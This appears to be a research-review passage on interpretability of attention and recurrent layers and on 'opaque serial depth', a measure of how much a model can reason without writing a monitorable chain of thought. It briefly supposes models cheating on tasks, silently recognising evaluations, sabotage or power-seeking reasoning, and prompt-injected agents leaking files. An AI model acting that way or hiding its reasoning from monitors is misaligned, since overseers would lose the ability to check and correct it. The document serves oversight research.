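Even an accurate attention pattern may not explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes this problem in Anthropic's circuit tracing, which draws a graph of how learned features inside a model influence one another and its output. Earlier versions froze the attention patterns, treating the weights from the actual run as fixed numbers. This made the influences easy to add up, but the graphs couldn't explain how the model had arrived at those weights.

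In the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph showed only that the model said "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues write that the missing information made the graphs useless for many prompts.

They address this by writing the query and the key as sums of features, which splits the attention score into contributions from pairs of one query feature and one key feature. For "Sally", the relevant heads searched both for any name and for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the keys at "Sally" in selected heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

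Getting this effect required editing about 3% to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate when some stop attending. The method also explains the attention scores but not the final weights, each of which depends on the scores at all positions.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the reason a head attends somewhere as a crucial part of finding a circuit. Recurrent layers pose a similar problem. MambaLRP holds the gates constant, so it doesn't explain why they had those values.

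### Finding a mechanism in Mamba without patterns

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how far researchers can get without attention patterns. The task is to complete a text such as "Anna, Ben and Carla went to the park. Carla and Anna gave a ball to", where the answer is "Ben". The known explanation of how GPT-2 does this relies on attention. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes "name mover" heads, which attend from the final "to" mainly to the right name and copy it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a Mamba with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which completes about 96% of such prompts correctly.

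Their main tool was patching:

1. Run the model on the original prompt.
2. Change a name so that a different answer is correct, run the model again, and save its internal activity.
3. Run the original prompt once more, but insert the saved activity at one layer and one token.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from the first answer towards the second.

Patching changes part of the computation and records the result, so it has a causal interpretation that an attention weight lacks. It also works on any architecture, but it requires many runs, since a 20-token prompt in a 48-layer model has 960 places to patch.

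The largest effects came from layers 0 and 39. To find out which layers move information between tokens, the researchers blocked this movement in every layer by feeding in activity from the changed prompt. They then unblocked layers one at a time, from most to least helpful, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always unblocked first, and layer 15 was also in every final set of unblocked layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to process each token separately.

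Next, to find where layer 39 stores the names, the researchers compared what each token writes to the state with the states at other positions, a rough substitute for an attention pattern. The writes that persisted came one token *after* each name. Either an earlier layer had already moved the names forward, or layer 39's own short convolution had done it. To find out which, the researchers patched the parts of the convolution separately. The part that brings in the previous token had the effect, which means layer 39 itself shifts the names by one position.

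A table of weights for the recurrence alone could easily mislead an investigator, because it would point to the comma after "Anna" instead of to "Anna". This is a good reason to include the convolution in any implicit attention table.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then tested whether layer 39 represents names linearly, meaning that adding and subtracting vectors can swap one name for another. For each name, they averaged the input to the recurrence over 50 to 100 prompts. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's preference as intended more than 95% of the time. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for the repeated names in the second sentence. The model seems to mark a name as repeated before layer 39. These edits changed what the layer was about to write to its state, so they are only indirect evidence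 of how the state stores names.

To search the whole network, they adapted edge attribution patching. The standard method simultaneously estimates the effect of patching each connection between layers. It multiplies the change a patch would make by the gradient of the result. For example, if a patch would change a number by 0.2 and the result changes by 3 for each unit change in that number, the estimate is 0.6. The method then adds the estimates over all tokens. Their positional version keeps a separate estimate for each token, which shows where in the text a connection matters.

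The connections link layers at the same token, so they still don't replace an attention pattern. Information moves between tokens inside a layer, so an investigator has to infer that movement from the layer's inputs and outputs.

The study reverse-engineered only part of the mechanism. It doesn't establish how the layers before 39 mark repeated names, how the later layers turn the result into a word, or why the shift occurs.

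### The same test on several architectures

Because patching doesn't depend on attention, researchers can use it to compare architectures directly. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models to recall values from a list of 32 pairs. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. They corrupted the key "C" in the list, which ruined the answer, and then restored the original activity between the first two layers at a single token. The table gives the average probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models:

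| Model | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value ("3") | Restored at the question (final "C") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer, the first layer moves information about the key to the value's position, and a later layer retrieves it from there. This is the two-step mechanism of induction heads. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer already moves the needed information to the question's position.

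Patching inside Mamba's layers showed that Mamba also works in two steps, but within a single layer. As in the small models of Koren and colleagues, the short convolution brings the key and its value together, and the recurrence retrieves the value. In this Mamba, the key and value usually meet at the position of the next key. Mamba failed at the task when the researchers removed the convolution. On a second task, where related items weren't always next to each other, a Mamba without the convolution learned the transformer's two-layer mechanism instead. The architecture doesn't determine the mechanism, so an auditor has to test each model. These were small models on artificial tasks, but the convolution was also central in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's pretrained model.

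### What the substitutes cost

Recurrent layers also have signals that are easy to compute, and these need testing just as attention weights do. Sunku Mohan and colleagues looked for induction in Mamba by comparing its states at matching positions in repeated text. The states were very similar, but this doesn't show that the model uses the repetition, since states can be similar simply because the model has just processed the same words.

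The gates are another signal. Jiang and Zhang (2026) found in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* that Mamba's step size Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that begins a text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, they identified 254 heads that responded especially to the opening marker. Disabling these heads cut the model's success at finding a hidden fact from 30 out of 30 to 0.

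That seems to identify the responsible heads, but another set of the same size, sharing only 13 heads with the first, had at least as large an effect on the model's predictions just after the marker. Changing Δ itself in the chosen heads moved the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads therefore affect the predictions, but mostly not through Δ, the signal that drew attention to them. Causal tests on a recurrent layer can show that a component is important without showing that it is the only one.

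Transformers also have more mature tools. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that patching recovered the main parts of GPT-2's known circuit for the name task in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor. Researchers can also cut the link between two tokens in one head by setting its attention weight to zero, as *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) describes. A recurrent layer has no such weight, so researchers would have to calculate the earlier token's contribution and subtract it from what the layer reads at the later token.

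In the hybrid models that companies now deploy, the remaining attention layers still produce attention patterns, and these layers appear to do most of the exact retrieval. If an agent copied an account number from a web page, the patterns might well show which page it came from. They are less likely to help if the page changed the agent's behaviour through the recurrent state, because the attention layers might not give that page unusual weight.

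## Recurrence and reasoning that is never written down

An overseer can sometimes read what the model writes instead of examining its internals. Many models reason in text before they answer, and Taylor and colleagues describe this chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors currently have. It can show that a model is cheating on a task or has noticed an evaluation. For the agent that emailed a confidential file, it might even include a reference to the web page that contained the instruction.

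The chain of thought is good evidence of a model's reasoning only if the model has to use it. A model that could reason for thousands of steps inside a recurrent state might write none of them down. This is a serious worry for recurrent networks in general, but a much smaller one for the recurrent layers in today's models, because each token changes their state in a very simple way.

### Why a transformer has to write

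In a transformer, information can move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but it can't move back to lower layers. If layer 40 computes a result at token 10, layer 41 can use it at token 11, but layer 5 can't. A long enough chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous result will therefore run out of layers. To continue, the model has to write a token, which enters again at the bottom layer and which an overseer can read.

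One pass through the layers can do a huge amount of work in parallel, so the argument covers only tasks that need many dependent steps. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives planning as an example. If widely held conjectures in complexity theory are right, some planning problems can't be solved in a few dependent steps, however much work happens in parallel.

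Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that many of the most dangerous things a model could do in secret require extended reasoning. Plotting to gain power, for instance, seems to require drawing up a strategy and revising it. A single small act of sabotage may take far less reasoning, and the chain of thought need not mention it.

### Opaque serial depth

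Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this argument into a number, which they define as follows:

1. Write the model's computation as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes one or two numbers.
2. Find the longest path through the circuit. Its length is the circuit's depth. Adding eight numbers has a depth of 3, because four additions can happen at once, then two, then one.
3. Among all circuits that compute the same function, take the smallest depth. A limit on size rules out a giant lookup table of every possible answer.
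4. Mark the points where a person can read what passes through, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is practically impossible, so researchers build a reasonably good one and report its depth as an upper limit. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open transformers, the limit is 11,662 levels at its maximum context. The length of the context accounts for only 340 of those levels, because each sum over 131,072 tokens takes only 17.

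Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give general bounds for several designs. Here L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the width of the model and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The letter O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The last column is an illustration with 64 layers, a width of 2,560, 100,000 tokens and 1,000 latent steps, using logarithms to base 2, rounded up:

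| Design | Bound | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 1,856 |
| Recurrent network in general | O((L + T) log D) | 1,200,768 |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | O(LK(log T + log D)) | 1,856,000 |

Each transformer layer sums numbers across its width and across the tokens, and the number of sequential operations in each sum grows logarithmically with the number of terms. In a recurrent network with L layers of width D that reads T tokens, a path can move up at most L times and forward at most T times, and each move adds about log D sequential operations. A latent chain of thought replaces written tokens with vectors that the model feeds back into its first layer, so each reasoning step adds another pass through all the layers.

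A recurrent model could do hundreds of times as much serial work as a transformer between readable tokens, according to the bound in the second row. But that bound assumes that each update can't start until the previous one has finished.

### How linear updates combine

A model's depth is defined as that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, however the model runs in practice. A Mamba layer updates its state one token at a time when it generates text, but a much shallower circuit can compute the same function.

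Each token changes a number s in the state to a × s + b, where a is the gate and b is the write. Applying two such updates in a row gives

a₂(a₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The result has the same form as a single update, so we can replace (a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) with one combined update, (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂), without knowing s.

The earlier three-token example, which ended with a state of 0.8, shows how this works once we add a fourth token. The new token has a gate of 0.5 and writes 3. The first token's gate doesn't matter, since the state starts at zero, so we can set it to 1:

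| Updates covered | Combined gate | Combined write |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Token 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Tokens 3 and 4 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| Tokens 1 to 4 | 0.225 | 3.4 |

Going token by token gives the same answer, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 3 = 3.4. But the circuit can combine tokens 1 and 2 at the same time as tokens 3 and 4, so it needs two levels of combination instead of four updates in sequence. With 1,024 tokens, the first level leaves 512 combined updates, the next leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. A million tokens need about 20 levels.

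This works only because the layer computes its gates, and what it writes to the state, from the input at each token without using the previous state. It can therefore compute them for all tokens at once. The LSTM networks in the 2019 dispute about attention compute their gates partly from the previous state, so they have to process tokens in order.

A nonlinear function in the update has the same effect. Suppose each token changes s to tanh(a × s + b), where tanh is a curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Two updates give tanh(a₂ × tanh(a₁ × s + b₁) + b₂), which no single update of that form can reproduce. Computing 1,024 such updates directly takes 1,024 sequential steps.

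Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, give reasons to think that no technique would remove this difference. They prove that nonlinear recurrent networks can solve problems that complexity theorists believe are much harder to parallelise. If the precision of the numbers grows only slowly with the text's length, a theoretical shortcut reduces the depth to about the square of the logarithm of that length. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, the square is roughly 256 to 400, while the logarithm is 16 to 20. With higher precision, even that shortcut probably doesn't exist.

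Information carried forward in a Mamba state from one token to the next is only scaled and added to. The nonlinear processing happens as information passes up through the layers, of which the model has a fixed number. Mamba's depth therefore has the same general form as a transformer's, L(log T + log D), and Sheffield and colleagues conclude that it is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's.

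Low depth limits how long a model can reason without writing, but the model can still remember things it hasn't written down. For example, it could recognise a test at token 50 and carry that fact in a recurrent state or an attention cache for ten thousand tokens without ever mentioning it in its chain of thought. An auditor would therefore still have a reason to read the state.

### The extra depth of delta-rule layers

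Gated DeltaNet and KDA also have linear updates, but their gates are harder to combine. In Mamba, each number in the state has its own gate, so combining two gates takes one multiplication. These delta-rule layers use a whole matrix to fade and partly erase the state, so combining two updates means multiplying two matrices.

When each key has 128 numbers, each entry of the product is a sum of 128 smaller products. Computing this sum takes one level for the multiplications and seven for the additions, and adding the new write takes one more. A straightforward circuit for 1,024 tokens thus needs about 10 × 9 = 90 levels, compared with 10 × 2 = 20 for Mamba. For a million tokens, it needs about 180, compared with about 40 for Mamba.

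To see how much this matters, we can compare it with a complete transformer layer. Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where d is the width, S is the length of the text, and both logarithms are rounded up. With a width of 8,192 and about a million tokens, one layer has a depth of 52 + 20 + 17 = 89. The recurrence in one delta-rule layer could therefore be about twice as deep as an entire transformer layer, though a better circuit might reduce the difference. This is a real increase, but it's tiny compared with a million sequential steps.

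Merrill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their analysis, for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, delta-rule layers have a parallel running time about 3 times that of the class of circuits that covers transformers and Mamba.

The extra depth also seems to give these layers abilities that Mamba lacks. When Merrill and colleagues trained models to multiply a long chain of matrices, nonlinear networks and linear delta-rule networks learned the task, while transformers and Mamba didn't. On a harder task, deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, only the nonlinear networks did well. A delta-rule model may therefore be able to do some long calculations internally that a transformer would have to write down.

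How far this applies to deployed models depends on details of the update. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a DeltaNet with fixed precision can't track in its state whether the number of ones in a text is odd or even if the correction strength β stays between 0 and 1, as it does in the update rule described earlier. It can if β may go up to 2.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of the measure

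Sheffield and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, use a version of opaque serial depth with a stricter rule for what counts as readable. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it from human-readable material, if the model hasn't gained new symbols that lack a human-readable meaning, and if nobody has retrained the model to use the tokens as a code for something else. Developers can apply this rule to a planned model before training it.

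By this measure, depth has grown slowly. None of the open models with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000, and Sheffield and colleagues project growth of about 22% a year if current scaling trends continue. Kimi K3 is a recent exception, with KDA layers that give it significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers have. Sheffield and colleagues call this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring.

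They also think Kimi K3 is probably less concerning than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. The calculation above suggests why. The measure counts levels added by recurrence and levels added by stacking equally, but the recurrence multiplies and adds gates and writes that the layer has already computed, whereas each additional layer applies a new set of learned weights and nonlinear functions.

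DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how misleading that can be. Each of its 61 layers runs two routines that repeatedly rescale a table of 16 numbers, and each routine adds about 100 levels. Together they add about 12,200 levels (2 × 100 × 61), although they have no learned parameters and handle far too little information to do any dangerous reasoning. Without them, the longest remaining path would be 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a future version could give less weight to paths with little computation.

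The numbers also depend on how depth is counted. For Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues got 1,954 because they allowed more powerful basic operations and counted more tightly. An automatic calculator using Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rules gives 5,728. All three are upper limits for the same model, so comparing two models' depths means little unless both are counted the same way.

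A low score doesn't guarantee a readable chain of thought either. Reinforcement learning can turn a model's reasoning into abbreviations and fragments that nobody understands, and the score stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a measure that developers can calculate in advance. The score estimates how much silent reasoning the architecture permits, so developers still have to test how well people or other models can follow what a particular model writes.

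### Looped layers and latent reasoning

Discussions of "recurrent" models often mix up designs with very different depths. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes horizontal recurrence, which carries a compressed state from token to token as Mamba does, from vertical recurrence, which repeats processing to increase the effective number of layers.

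Looped transformers such as Ouro are the simplest case of vertical recurrence. They run the whole stack k times for each token, which multiplies the depth by k, so a 32-layer model that loops twice has about the same depth as a 64-layer model that doesn't loop. Raschka points out that looping adds hidden computation in the same way as ordinary layers do, and doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought.

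But loops are easier to add than layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an experimental model called Huginn was trained with up to 32 loops and could then run with 64. A developer who wants more hidden reasoning from such a model may only have to change a setting, while Mamba has no comparable setting.

The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped layers. OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of the technique, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders don't know how many loops Astra runs, or whether its architecture explains why its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models.

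Latent reasoning raises the depth much more. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds its final hidden vector back into its first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps are a thousand times as deep as a single pass. Requiring the model to write text as well doesn't reduce the depth if a hidden vector still returns to the first layer with each token, because the longest path then runs through the vectors and bypasses the text.

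Even an attention cache can let hidden results return to an earlier stage of processing. In some looped designs, the first loop at one token can read cache entries that the last loop wrote at an earlier token. Information can then return from the last loop to the first at every token, and the depth of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, as Sheffield and colleagues note. An overseer should therefore check whether a model has such a path. The presence of a recurrent state is a poor guide, since a Mamba layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token.

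### States that outlast a conversation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider memory that a model keeps between conversations in a form that people can't read. If the model reads this memory, processes it and writes the result back, each conversation can build on the hidden results of the last one. After a thousand conversations, an item in memory may be the product of a thousand passes through the model. The numbers of layers, tokens and dimensions don't limit the depth of this hidden computation, because they don't limit the number of conversations.

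A saved recurrent state can become this kind of memory, but how quickly its depth grows depends on how the operator reuses it. If the operator of a purely recurrent model restores each layer's saved state and convolution buffer to the same layer, the new session continues the old recurrence as if all the text were one long conversation, and the updates still combine in pairs. For Mamba, 1,024 sessions of 1,024 tokens each would need 20 levels of combination, compared with 10 for a single session. The depth has no fixed limit, since the sessions could continue forever, but it grows very slowly.

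The growth is much faster if the system processes the saved state and feeds the result into the model's lower layers. For example, a developer might train a small network to turn the final state into a few vectors and put them before the next session's prompt. Each session then adds the depth of another full pass through the model. If an operator says only that the system "saves its state", an overseer can't tell from that which of these two arrangements it uses.

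The calculation for the simple reload also treats the old text as readable, even if no one kept it. If the operator deletes the transcripts and keeps only the states, the measured depth stays low even though the readable steps no longer exist.

Sheffield and colleagues count chains of unreadable memories towards a model's depth. They are somewhat less concerned about memory that operates over long periods than about a hidden loop at every reasoning step, and they discuss an alternative definition that would exempt very slow loops, such as those that take one step a day or a week.

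They also worry about groups of agents that exchange hidden states instead of messages, which could do far more unreadable computation than any single agent. A fixed-size state would be convenient to pass between copies of the same model. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how such designs affect monitoring.

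### Reading the hidden steps directly

All these depth figures assume that hidden vectors are unreadable. If an overseer could read them reliably, they would count as readable points, and the opaque depth would fall. Engels and colleagues tested whether such vectors can be read in DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes a block of text all at once and then revises the whole block up to 48 times. It passes the current tokens and one hidden vector per position from each revision to the next.

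If nobody can read those vectors, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. (It usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which makes the practical figure about a third as large.) Engels and colleagues checked whether the vectors carry anything beyond a few words:

1. They took the words that the model considered for each position and kept the information only about those with a probability above 3%.
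2. They rebuilt the hidden vectors from this reduced information at every revision.
3. They ran the model on tests of coding, mathematics and science, where it did as well as before.
4. They examined the remaining words on 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% matched or resembled words that ended up at the same position or nearby.

If we accept these words as a readable account of what the vectors contain, the depth drops to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Other models also monitored the written output of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 about equally well.

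This is stronger evidence than a lens reading alone, because the model still worked when it had little more than the readable content to use. But readable steps don't always make the whole process easy to follow. In one example, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. It first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it. Someone reading only the final text would miss a step that the answer depended on.

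Sheffield and colleagues welcome this kind of work but doubt it can fully replace a written chain of thought, and they expect it to become less effective as models grow. They argue that models with a lot of hidden reasoning may learn to pursue several lines of thought at once or to use concepts that have no human equivalent. This is a prediction with no experiment to support it, but Engels and colleagues also warn against generalising from their own result. DiffusionGemma builds its hidden vectors from word vectors, which keeps them close to words, and heavy training on outcomes could make a later model's vectors harder to interpret.

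A probe can also seem to have found hidden reasoning when it hasn't. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a tiny looped transformer on a task where the input leaked information about the reward. Probes on every loop scored perfectly, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes on the input alone. The scores therefore gave no evidence that the probes had detected reasoning in the loops.

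Recurrent states haven't yet passed a test like the one on DiffusionGemma. Wang and Reid could read many unstated concepts from Mamba's state, but they didn't replace the state with those concepts and check whether the model still worked. Replacing it with only a handful of words per layer probably wouldn't work, since a state also has to preserve names, numbers and the connections between them. A more realistic experiment would replace only the part of the state that affects one decision and check whether the model makes the same decision for the same reasons.
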